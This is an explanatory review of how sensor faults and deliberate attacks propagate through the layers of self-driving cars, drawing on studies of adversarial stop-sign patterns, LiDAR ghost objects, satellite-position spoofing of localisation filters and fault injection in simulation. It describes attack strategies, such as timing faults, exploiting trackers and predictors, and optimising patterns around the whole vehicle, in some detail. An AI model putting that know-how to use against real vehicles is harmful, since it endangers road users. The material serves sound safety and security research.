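# Cascading failures across the layers of an autonomous system, and the checks meant to contain them

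## What are the layers of an autonomous system, and when does a failure cascade?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a drone, that senses its surroundings, works out its own position and the positions of things near it, plans a course and moves, with no person steering. Engineers usually build its software as a chain of stages, called layers, each of which uses the output of earlier ones. This division lets one team improve pedestrian detection without changing the braking software. However, later layers get little information about the world except through earlier ones, so a mistake near the start of the chain can reach the end indistinguishable from correct data.

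*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, finds this chain of perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control in cars, ground robots and drones. The emphasis varies between them. A car has to know which lane it is in, so it compares its sensor data with a detailed map, and it also tracks other road users. A drone must above all stay level, and PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, runs its lowest control loop about 400 times a second. Some developers instead train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, a design that *SoK* does not cover.

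Security engineers also use "layer" in another sense. In *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues divide a vehicle into physical, network, software and data layers, with the wider fleet and its cloud services on top. Their scheme classifies the equipment an intruder might enter. The layers that matter for cascades are the stages of computation from sensing to control.

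### One camera frame on its way to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the maximum braking rate for such a car as 6 metres per second squared. A car that brakes at rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so this car needs 13.4²/12, or about 15 metres. At 3.4 metres per second squared, a gentler rate the paper also tests, it needs about 26 metres.

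Suppose the car processes ten camera frames a second, so it moves 1.34 metres between frames. If the sign comes into view 45 metres before the stop line, the car can travel another 30 metres before it must brake as hard as it can to stop at the line. Covering that distance takes a little over two seconds, or about 22 frames.

The first layer is sensing. The car's camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of coloured pixels. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures them with radio waves. A satellite receiver gives the car's position, and an inertial unit measures its acceleration and rotation.

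Perception turns the pixels into objects. A neural network outputs a box around the sign and the label "stop sign". It can miss even a clean sign in sunshine. In road recordings by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v3, a common detector, found the sign in every frame within 20 metres but in only 80 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres.

Localisation estimates the car's position and heading, often by matching sensor data against the stored map. The system uses this estimate to calculate the distance to the stop line. Perception and localisation both rely on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of an object or of the car's position.

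Tracking links detections from successive frames into one object with a history and a speed. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be by now, then corrects the prediction with the new detection (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020, *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*). Trackers also have rules for when a track begins and ends. With the settings that Wang and colleagues take from Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system, the software creates a track after three detections in a row and deletes it after five misses in a row, so one missed frame changes little.

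Prediction extends the tracks a few seconds into the future, which is trivial for a stop sign but is most of the difficulty in handling a pedestrian at the kerb. Planning then computes a path and a speed along it, in this case slowing the car to a stop at the line, and control converts the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) examined two driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu, in which a final stage smooths the commands to prevent sudden jumps.

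The car slows, and the camera records the next frame from a new place. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has width *fL*/*D* in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At full speed, the car moves from 20 metres to 18.7 metres from the sign in one frame, so the sign's image grows by about 7 per cent. It grows by less if the car is already braking. The chain is therefore a loop. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues draw it running from the environment through sensors and computing to action, and back to the environment.

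New frames tend to correct a momentary error. But if an error keeps the car from braking, the car reaches the next frame closer to the hazard and moving faster than it should be, with less room to recover. Recorded video cannot reproduce this effect because the footage stays the same whatever the software commands. Reproducing it requires a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a real vehicle, where the system's actions change what it senses next.

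### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. If low sun washes out the image and the car runs the stop sign, the glare is the fault and the missing box in the detector's output is an error. The failure occurs when the car crosses the line, which anyone at the junction can see.

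The same scheme applies to the components inside the system. An error that reaches one component's output is a failure of that component and an external fault for the next. For example, the detector fails to report a stop sign, the tracker deletes the sign's track, and the planner computes a path with no stop. A failure cascades when an error in one layer causes an error in the next, and so on until the vehicle behaves wrongly.

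Many errors never get that far. Avižienis and colleagues give redundancy as one reason, and note that some of it is unintentional because it is hard to build a system without any. An error may also do no harm if the system never uses the incorrect part of its state, or if correct data overwrites it in time. A single missed frame of the stop sign is harmless because the track survives it and a new frame arrives a tenth of a second later.

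Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, treat the same process statistically. They call an error primary if it arises within a module, and propagated if bad input from an earlier stage triggers it. In their example, a poor image causes a missed detection, which causes the software to misplace an object on the road. An upstream error raises the risk of a downstream one without guaranteeing it. A missed sign looks the same in the log whether the image or the detector was at fault, so counting misses does not show which layer needs repair.

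An early error becomes a cascade only if it gets through every layer between the sensor and the wheels while the car still depends on the information it has lost. Zhang and colleagues hold that a sensor attack matters only if the disturbance survives fusion and the later modules and alters the vehicle's physical behaviour.

### What an attacker can choose

Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault that needs an existing weakness to enter the system. Wan and colleagues also sort causes by intent. Glare, sensor noise, memory bits flipped by radiation, ageing chips and software bugs are unintentional, while altered images, poisoned training data and induced memory errors are deliberate. Both kinds can produce the same error inside the chain, such as a missing bounding box. But accidental faults are spread across all moments and parts of the system, and most are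 harmless, whereas an attacker can choose the time, place and combination of faults.

The stop sign example shows how much the timing of a fault matters. Suppose the sign disappears from the planner's input for one second while the car holds its speed. If this starts 45 metres from the line, the car has 31.6 metres left when the sign reappears and can still stop gently. If it starts at 25 metres, the car has only 11.6 metres left and crosses the line at about 14 mph, even braking as hard as it can.

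In 2019, Jha and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such choices. Their search method took under four hours to pick out 561 of 98,400 possible faults in simulated driving as the most dangerous, and 460 of these caused a hazard. All 460 fell within 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Random injection took several weeks and 5,000 runs, and produced no hazard. In one of the chosen cases, another driver cut in on a motorway and reduced the car's safety margin, the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance, from 20 metres to 2. At that instant the method raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed.

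The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of timing. Drawing 5,000 faults at random from the same list would on average have hit about 23 of the 460, so the kind of fault probably also contributed to the random runs' result of zero. The random runs included single-bit flips in a processor, fewer than 2 per cent of which disturbed the controls, whereas the list consisted of module outputs forced to their minimum or maximum.

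Still, the 2020 study by Jha and colleagues points to the same conclusion, though it tested attacks rather than faults. In simulation, interfering with random objects at random times caused no accidents, while interfering with a selected object at a computed moment caused accidents in 52.6 per cent of runs. This was a strong attacker, who had the driving software's source code and could alter the live camera feed.

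The layer where a fault starts affects both how much harm it does and how easily an outsider can cause it. In Wan and colleagues' simulated drone, a single flipped bit did more harm in planning or control than in perception, where neighbouring data could make up for one corrupted cell of the map. But outsiders can reach the early layers most easily, since anyone can put something in front of a camera, while the planner sits deep inside the computer.

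Sensor fusion protects well against separate faults in a camera and a LiDAR, because independent faults seldom occur at the same time. This redundancy is defeated by a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Fog can cause one by accident, and an attacker can try to cause one deliberately. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues survey include physical objects that both camera and LiDAR fail to detect.

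### The threat and the proposed defences

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, set these dangers out in a table, layer by layer. They give the merging of sensor data a layer of its own, "knowledge processing", and call the planning layer "decision-making". They also add layers for the driver's controls and for communication with other vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud. These are the rows that bear on the chain from sensor to brake:

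| Layer | Attack | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | False signals to LiDAR, radar or camera; images altered to mislead the detector | Extra sensors, training on altered images, anomaly detection |
| Knowledge processing | Poisoned data, manipulated fusion | Trusted data sources, anomaly detection, checks for altered files, backup modules |
| Decision-making | Tampered models, misleading inputs to the planner | Model validation, robustness tests, agreement among redundant decisions |
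| Control | Injected steering or brake commands, hidden malicious software | Integrity monitoring, secure start-up, anomaly detection on actuator signals |
| Cross-layer coordinator | Poisoning at an early stage that spreads through the layers | Consistency checks across layers, layered anomaly detection, failover |

The coordinator's row describes what happens when an attack on another layer succeeds. Corrupted data spreads, and the whole system becomes unsafe. The row doesn't add a new way into the vehicle. It applies to any attack or fault that corrupts a stage near the start of the chain, such as a sensor or a detection model, although "poisoning" often means tampering with training data.

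A consistency check tests whether two sources that should agree do agree. A cross-layer consistency check compares sources in different layers, such as the motion the planner has computed and the motion the car's sensors measure. Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a model of normal behaviour, and layered anomaly detection does this at several stages of the chain. Failover switches to a simpler or separate fallback module when the main one looks untrustworthy.

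Tsai and colleagues put a cross-layer coordinator in charge of monitoring anomalies, enforcing consistency between layers and reconfiguring the system when something is wrong. They warn that because the coordinator influences every layer, an error in it can itself cascade through the whole vehicle.

Hamad and colleagues use a different set of layers but also argue that separate defences will not be effective unless designers make them work together. The argument is sensible, but neither work tests such an architecture as a whole. Tsai and colleagues describe the coordinator's duties, and their trials on the QCar, a small test vehicle, concentrate on the perception and knowledge-processing layers.

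## How does a false measurement grow into a dangerous manoeuvre?

If a car brakes hard on an empty road, its log may show that the planner responded correctly to a reported obstacle, because the original mistake, which may have been small, happened earlier in the chain. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes tracing such mistakes as a common difficulty for engineers, because small failures in early components show up later in the pipeline and a failed test rarely stops the software where the error began. Zhang and colleagues instead start from a corrupted sensor and graph the later errors it can cause.

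### The error-propagation graph

Some nodes in the graph stand for attacks, such as false laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR, and others stand for errors inside the system, such as detecting an obstacle that does not exist. A path along the arrows between nodes ends in a physical outcome, such as a collision or hard braking. Attacks, internal errors and physical outcomes correspond roughly to faults, errors and failures.

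Each arrow has a condition that must hold before one node can lead to the next. An arrow can also start from several nodes. For example, an object may disappear from the fused camera and LiDAR output only when both sensors miss it.

The conditions refer to six attributes, which Zhang and colleagues assign to each node:

| Attribute | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error | Low, medium, high |
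| Continuity | How many frames the error affects | Low: one frame. Medium: several, but not reliably. High: every frame |
| Intensity | The size of the error compared with ordinary faults | Low: looks the same. Medium: noticeable, with limited effect. High: well beyond them |
| Distance | How near to the vehicle the error takes effect | Close, medium, far |
| Moving target | Whether the attacked vehicle is moving | True, false |
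| Changing error | Whether the error's value changes over time | True, false |

By default, an error inherits the attributes of the error that caused it. Other rules then cap these values. If the attack depends on conditions nobody can control, such as the weather, its precision can be medium at most. Its continuity can also be medium at most if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames.

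An error must meet certain conditions to affect the later layers. It needs at least medium continuity to affect tracking and high continuity to affect prediction, and in both cases its value must change over time. It can cause hard braking or a collision only if it occurs close to a moving vehicle. False data from one sensor passes through sensor fusion only if it dominates the fused result.

On their own, these requirements would stop many errors. A false object that the detector reports in 70 per cent of frames has only medium continuity, so it could not affect prediction, and a false object at medium distance could not cause hard braking. But two more rules let such errors through. Tracking raises continuity from medium to high, and prediction can reduce distance from medium to close.

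The graph organises expert judgement and contains no probabilities, so it can show that an error could travel from sensor to brakes, but not how often it would. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 other security researchers to each check the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects, at least 90 per cent of them rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with its treatment of uncertainty.

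### How tracking and prediction enlarge an error

A tracker has to keep following an object when detection briefly fails. With the Autoware.AI settings described earlier, one detection in every five frames is enough to maintain an existing track. The rule that preserves a briefly hidden stop sign therefore also turns a flickering false object into a steady one, and the later layers receive no information that it flickered.

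A track also stores a velocity, which can outlast the error that produced it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes a detector that briefly reports a car in slightly the wrong place. If the tracker attaches the misplaced detection to the car's existing track, the track acquires a false velocity and moves away from the real car. After the detector recovers, the false track remains until it has gone enough frames without a matching detection to be deleted. The real car has no track until the detector has reported it often enough to start a new one. At ten frames a second, the Autoware.AI limits of five misses and three detections would make these periods about 0.5 and 0.3 seconds. An error in a single frame may not cause this, because the tracker can match the recovered detection to the old track if the two are still close together.

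Tracks also go wrong without an attacker. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that trackers often break tracks or switch identities in crowded scenes, and that most published results score below 72 per cent on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker keeps each object's identity. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) points out that if two objects swap identities, the predictor uses the wrong history for each. Yet nearly all forecasting methods assume the tracks are reliable.

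Prediction then multiplies any error in velocity by the length of the forecast. The simplest predictor assumes that an object keeps its present velocity *v*, so after *T* seconds it will have moved from position *p* to *p* + *vT*. An error of δ*p* in position and δ*v* in velocity becomes an error of δ*p* + *T*δ*v* in the predicted position.

Suppose the measured position of a car in the next lane drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per frame, although the real car is driving straight. After five frames the position is wrong by only half a metre. But at ten frames a second the drift looks like a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, so a forecast three seconds ahead is wrong by 3.5 metres. That is about the width of a lane, so the planner receives a forecast of the car cutting in front of the autonomous vehicle.

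This arithmetic explains two of the graph's entry requirements. The error has to change over time, because a constant offset produces no false velocity. It also has to last more than one frame, because a tracker's filter smooths out most of the error from a single misplaced frame. Modern predictors are neural networks that take lanes and neighbouring vehicles into account, and they may enlarge an error more or less than the simple formula does.

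Natural tracking errors often persist from frame to frame. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) imitates them in training with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random process whose values stay close to the previous one but drift back towards a mean. Averaging over several frames removes much of the noise that changes independently in each frame, but a run of errors in the same direction is harder to remove because it resembles real movement.

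Errors spread partly because each layer usually passes on only its best estimate. Standard predictors treat detections as exact, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field. The alternatives it describes include passing on the uncertainty of each position, keeping several possible tracks for each object, and predicting directly from detections without a tracker. The last option removes tracking errors but throws away useful information.

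In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two designs in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software. The design that passed perception uncertainty on to later layers handled complex scenes better, but the researchers warn that such planners may be sensitive to badly calibrated uncertainty. This design would presumably do little to stop an attack that makes a detector report wrong results with high confidence.

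### The ghost vehicle

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their graph with an attack in which false laser returns make a LiDAR report a vehicle that is not there. The attacker wants the car to brake hard for it.

On the direct path, the detector reports a false object, or ghost, just ahead, the ghost survives sensor fusion, and the planner brakes. The ghost must appear at close range, where LiDAR is hardest to deceive. A real vehicle nearby reflects a dense pattern of points, while an attacker can add only a limited number within a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false returns harder to synchronise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating a ghost within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

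The five-metre figure fits slow traffic best. At 30 mph, a stationary object 15 metres ahead requires maximum braking. The distance that counts as close therefore grows with speed, but the graph has no attribute for speed.

The path through tracking and prediction starts further away. The ghost appears at medium distance, in several frames but not all of them, and its position changes. This medium continuity is enough for the tracker to accept the detections and join them into one continuous track with a speed. The track now has high continuity, so the predictor can use it. The predictor extends the track into the car's path, which changes the distance from medium to close. The planner then brakes to avoid a collision that exists only in the forecast. The attacker never has to place a false object directly in front of the car.

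This route avoids the problem of distance, but the false object has to move plausibly for long enough to build up a history. Zhang and colleagues call this achievable with existing techniques, though elsewhere in the survey they write that amplification through tracking and prediction demands high precision and continuity from the original attack. They did not carry out the ghost attack themselves, and production software has safeguards that could stop the error from spreading. The example therefore gives good reason to think that testing a LiDAR only against nearby ghosts would miss a threat, but weaker reason to think that the longer route is easy in practice.

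### Three demonstrations on recorded drives

Zhang and colleagues do test three other routes in the survey, using nuScenes, a public collection of sensor recordings from real drives. They chained three published models. BEVFusion detects objects from combined camera and LiDAR data, AB3DMOT tracks them, and Trajectron++ predicts their paths.

In the first demonstration, the researchers switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. AB3DMOT tracks each class separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and dropped the car's track, along with its history. The new track contained less than half a second of movement, too little for Trajectron++ to begin a forecast. The system therefore had no predicted path for the car, even though it had detected an object in the right place throughout.

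An attacker needs less control to do this than to remove a car from the detector's output. Other software may respond differently, but Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, also consider an object's type when matching detections to tracks. Before its fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car similarly lost an object's history after repeatedly changing its label.

Another demonstration delayed the LiDAR data by one second while the camera data arrived on time. BEVFusion combined the two as if they had been recorded at the same moment. It put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. A car at 30 mph would have moved more than 13 metres in that second.

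Earlier tests of misaligned sensors typically assumed delays of under half a second, but Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on perception software that sometimes caused delays of more than eight seconds. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data, so the result may not apply to other detectors.

The remaining demonstration left detection and tracking intact but corrupted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, which made all the surrounding traffic appear in the wrong place. With one such error, Trajectron++ predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, which could make a planner brake or swerve.

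These proofs of concept show that an error can pass from one model to the next, but none has a reported success rate, and the displaced position produced the false forecast only "under a certain perturbation". They also didn't include a planner or a moving car, so they don't show the vehicle itself behaving wrongly, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) call a system-level failure in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*.

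### Errors that accumulate

Some errors grow because the system adds new data to an estimate that is already wrong. The clearest historical example is in localisation, where *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied how false satellite positions affected Baidu Apollo's position fusion, which also uses LiDAR and an inertial unit.

Like the trackers described earlier, the software uses a Kalman filter. Here the prediction comes from the car's measured motion, and each new position measurement corrects it:

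new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The gain *K* sets how far a measurement can move the estimate. It is larger when the filter's estimate is uncertain and smaller when the measurement is uncertain. An outlier test protects the filter by rejecting or limiting any measurement too far from the prediction. The usual threshold corresponds to about two standard deviations.

Apollo received satellite positions once a second and LiDAR positions five times a second, so the filter could normally correct its estimate five times between one false satellite reading and the next. Suppose each false reading pushes the estimate sideways by *e*, and a fraction *r* of the error remains when the next false one arrives. The error then builds up as *e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which approaches *e*/(1 − *r*).

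If each LiDAR correction removes half of the error, *r* is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the total never gets much above *e*. If each correction removes only a tenth, *r* is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the total approaches 2.4*e*. If the filter rejects the LiDAR altogether, *r* is 1 and the total grows without limit. The real filter also estimates velocity, so its errors can grow faster than in this sum.

Shen and colleagues searched for the largest error that false readings could cause within ten seconds. With noise-free artificial data, it was under 8 centimetres. On a four-minute recording of a real drive, fusion kept the error below 0.9 metres in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows. A deviation of roughly 0.9 metres would take a car off a local road. In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially.

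The difference came mainly from the system's level of uncertainty. When the LiDAR positions or the filter's own estimate was uncertain, the filter gave more weight to the satellite data. The false satellite readings then moved the estimate so far that correct LiDAR positions failed the outlier test, which is meant to exclude bad data. The filter rejected those positions, leaving nothing to correct the estimate.

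These figures come from one version of one company's software, and the main search used a single short recording. But the same mechanism can arise in any filter that evaluates new measurements by their distance from its current estimate, because that estimate may be wrong.

### One position estimate, many users

A tracking error usually affects one or two objects, whereas a localisation error affects everything the car places on its map. To place an object on the map, the software takes the object's position relative to the car, rotates it by the car's heading and adds the car's position. An error in the car's position therefore shifts every object by the same amount. The shift caused by a heading error grows with distance, so an error of 2 degrees misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres to the side.

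A position error that changes over time also makes stationary objects appear to move. If the error grows by 10 centimetres per frame at 10 frames per second, every parked car appears to move at 1 metre per second. The tracker may be working perfectly and still report all of them as moving.

Zhang and colleagues list object detection, prediction and planning among the functions that depend on localisation. Sensor data can depend on it too. A moving LiDAR needs the car's estimated motion to line up the points in its scan, and earlier researchers proposed distorting the scan through false satellite positions. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, since it needs the victim's own LiDAR image, but the satellite receiver and the LiDAR are still less independent than they appear. Localisation can thus cause a common-cause failure even when each sensor has its own hardware.

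In the systems that Shen and colleagues examined, perception was used only to detect obstacles, and localisation alone determined whether the car was leaving the road. A car could therefore detect every vehicle around it correctly and still drive over a kerb if its localisation was wrong.

The map is another shared input, and some systems build it from their sensors while driving. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) explains that predictors use the map's lanes to narrow down where other vehicles might go, and the planner uses it to choose a safe and legal route. A misplaced lane can therefore distort both the forecast and the plan.

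### Feedback through the car's own motion

Shen and colleagues describe how a false position estimate can push a car off course when it is trying to stay in the centre of its lane. If the estimate shifts to the right while the car is really in the centre, the controller steers left. It keeps correcting until the estimate is back in the centre and it detects no remaining error, but by then the real car is too far left by the same distance. Apollo's controller repeats this process 100 times a second, so a precise controller makes the car's real offset closely match the error in the estimate.

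The propagation graph's full set of rules records closed-loop effects only as written comments, so the six attributes cannot express whether the car's response shrinks or enlarges an error. Determining which happens requires a closed-loop test.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations in which a car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, finding a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. In 9,661 of the runs, they altered the information passing from perception to control by hiding vehicles, moving them, adding false ones or delaying the data. The odds of a collision in these runs were 3.09 times those in the unaltered runs, where roughly one crossing in a hundred ended in a crash. Hiding a vehicle was the most dangerous change, raising the odds to 5.2 times normal, while adding a false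 vehicle raised them to 2.2 times normal.

The paper also reports that the vehicles' closest distance fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 on average, but the injected errors cannot fully explain this. In the half of the test programme that used permanent errors, each run had a single chance of receiving one, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent, so only about 18 per cent of those runs would have contained an error. Yet the average distance across those runs fell by 1.73 metres. For the errors alone to cause that, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the original 8.62. Something else must have differed between the altered and unaltered runs, so comparisons among the altered runs are safer.

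One of these supports the graph's emphasis on continuity. For intermittent errors, the software made the random decision anew in every control cycle, about 70 times a second. The average amount of error was therefore about the same as with permanent errors, but it was scattered over time. The odds of a collision were 2.34 times normal with intermittent errors and 3.86 times normal with permanent ones.

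Delays had a similar threshold. Data that arrived 0.29 seconds late had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. At the traffic's top speed of 54 kilometres an hour, a vehicle moves 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds.

The simulation had one junction and a deliberately simple controller. The direction of an error mattered as much as its size. Rotating the detected positions 25 degrees to the right, as a heading error might, raised the odds of a collision to 7.2 times normal, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. Hiding the third vehicle in the line cut the odds to about a quarter of normal, as did using that vehicle to create a false one.

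## Why do most attacks on one module never move the vehicle?

Research on hiding objects from self-driving cars has usually measured success by whether the detector misses the object. For example, researchers print a pattern on a stop sign, film it, and count the frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang and colleagues reviewed this work in 2023 and found that earlier studies had not checked whether a car would run the sign, so they tested representative published attacks in a complete driving system.

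### The stop-sign experiment

The experiment covered five attack-detector pairs. Wang and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often the detector found the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per band.

They then used these rates in a driving simulator. If a detector missed the sign in 60 per cent of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60 per cent of detections at that distance. The rest of the system was a tracker with a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual range for roads with stop signs, ten times in each setting.

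The attacks succeeded against the detector in about 45 per cent of cases on average, and the strongest in 71 per cent, but the car never crossed the stop line.

At 30 mph, the car from the first section has to start braking about 15 metres before the line, even if it brakes as hard as it can. Under one of the attacks on YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 15 metres. At ten frames a second, the car covers those five metres in about four frames. The chance of missing the sign in all four is 0.096⁴, or roughly 1 in 12,000, so the tracker almost always picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

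This calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Real misses tend to cluster, because the light and the viewing angle change little in a tenth of a second. In the extreme case, where the detector misses the sign in either all four frames or none, the chance rises to almost 1 in 10. The simulator also dropped detections at random, independently in each frame, so it may have underestimated the danger.

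### What the detector's score measures

The average success rate gives equal weight to all nine distance bands, including those where some detectors can't find an ordinary stop sign either. Applying the same average to the paper's figures for a clean sign gives this comparison, with the attacks under their published abbreviations:

| Detector | Attack | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
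| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71% | 66% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53% | 44% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53% | 44% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5% | 0% |

The highest-scoring attack raised its detector's miss rate by only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Much of the gap between fooling the detector and moving the car therefore comes from how researchers had been scoring detectors.

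The zero violations are also less informative in some settings. YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign beyond 20 metres, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from 35 mph. A later comparison in the paper includes only settings in which the car always stopped for a clean sign, so it leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The attack on Faster R-CNN hardly affected the detector. The best evidence that the rest of the system kept a working attack from causing a violation comes from YOLO v5, and from YOLO v3 at the two lower speeds.

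### Attacks designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then asked what would happen if an attacker took the rest of the car into account. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for sign sizes spread evenly over a wide range, but a moving car's camera records small images of a sign far more often than large ones. The image size, *s* = *fL*/*D* from the first section, grows slowly at first and quickly near the end, so a car travelling at speed *v* with a camera recording *η* frames a second captures sizes near *s* with a frequency proportional to *ηfL*/(*vs*²). Detections also matter little once the car is too close to stop.

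When the researchers changed the attacks to reflect both facts, the violation rate rose by an average of around 70 percentage points across the six settings in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. Either change alone raised it by only 20 to 28 points.

The redesigned attack was much more effective at higher speeds. Against YOLO v5, it caused a violation in every run at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph the car can brake as late as about 10 metres before the line, and the pattern hid the sign in only 4 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 metres. A version adjusted to work better at close range caused one violation in ten runs. The redesign had a large effect on the car, although it raised the attack's average score against the detector only from 41 to 62 per cent.

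Even the original attacks sometimes led to violations. At 35 mph, with the car braking at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, violations occurred under the original attack on YOLO v5 in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware.AI's. A car that brakes gently has to start braking further from the sign, where the attack works better. The average across all the combinations of tracker and braking rate that the researchers tried was 18 per cent. They don't report results without the attack for these combinations, so it may not have caused all of the violations.

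They also tested a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. With the original pattern, the car hit the wearer in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, though this ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the detector and speed. A version designed around the whole car raised the overall figure to 82 per cent. The finding that attacks on a detector don't change the car's motion thus holds for particular stop-sign attacks against a particular tracker and set of brakes. It is a good reason to distrust detector scores, but it doesn't show that cars are safe.

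### Why most faults disappear

Accidental faults show a similar gap between tests of a single module and tests of the whole system. Earlier experiments on neural networks in isolation found that up to 20 per cent of injected faults silently corrupted the output. Jha and colleagues tested complete driving systems in 2019 and found that under 2 per cent of single-bit faults disturbed the controls, and none of those led to a hazard. Another 7.35 per cent made the computer crash or hang, which the researchers expected a backup system to handle.

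They attribute the low figure partly to the software recalculating its outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so that correct data usually replaces a brief error before the error reaches the brakes. Kalman filters and the final smoothing stage weaken many of the errors that remain. The surroundings matter too, since a moment of unwanted acceleration does no harm on an empty road.

Their search tool, DriveFI, looks for the exceptions by selecting faults that would reduce a positive safety margin to zero or less. Simulating every candidate would have taken 615 days, so DriveFI predicts the car's motion after each fault using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each module's output depends on the other modules and on the previous moment. It found the 460 hazards mentioned in the first section this way.

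In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) had narrowed the search by hand. They listed the situations in which a command from openpilot would be dangerous, such as accelerating towards a car less than two or three seconds ahead, and injected faults only in those situations. This produced a wider range of hazards than random injection. In one example, faulty radar data made the software brake too briefly and then accelerate at the wrong time, and the simulated car hit the one in front.

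### Closed-loop tests since 2025

More recent experiments have introduced errors at other points in the chain. The vehicles reacted in every experiment, but the researchers often inserted the errors after the layers that would normally filter them out.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, altered the detected objects that reach a simulated car's safety controllers. One controller applies emergency braking when the time to collision (the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. On a motorway, a false object triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs. In most of those runs, the false object was present for less than 0.3 seconds.

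Missing objects were more dangerous. When the car ahead was missing from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of motorway runs ended in a collision, compared with none of the normal runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

False braking fell by 63.7 per cent when an object had to appear in three successive frames before emergency braking could begin. Autoware.AI's tracker applies a similar rule before it creates a track, so the simulated car was sensitive partly because it lacked such a filter. The study also doesn't show how often a real attack could produce these errors, because the researchers inserted them after detection. Its exact percentages need some caution because the paper gives 6.0 metres per second squared as the maximum braking in normal runs, but elsewhere reports normal braking above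 6.5.

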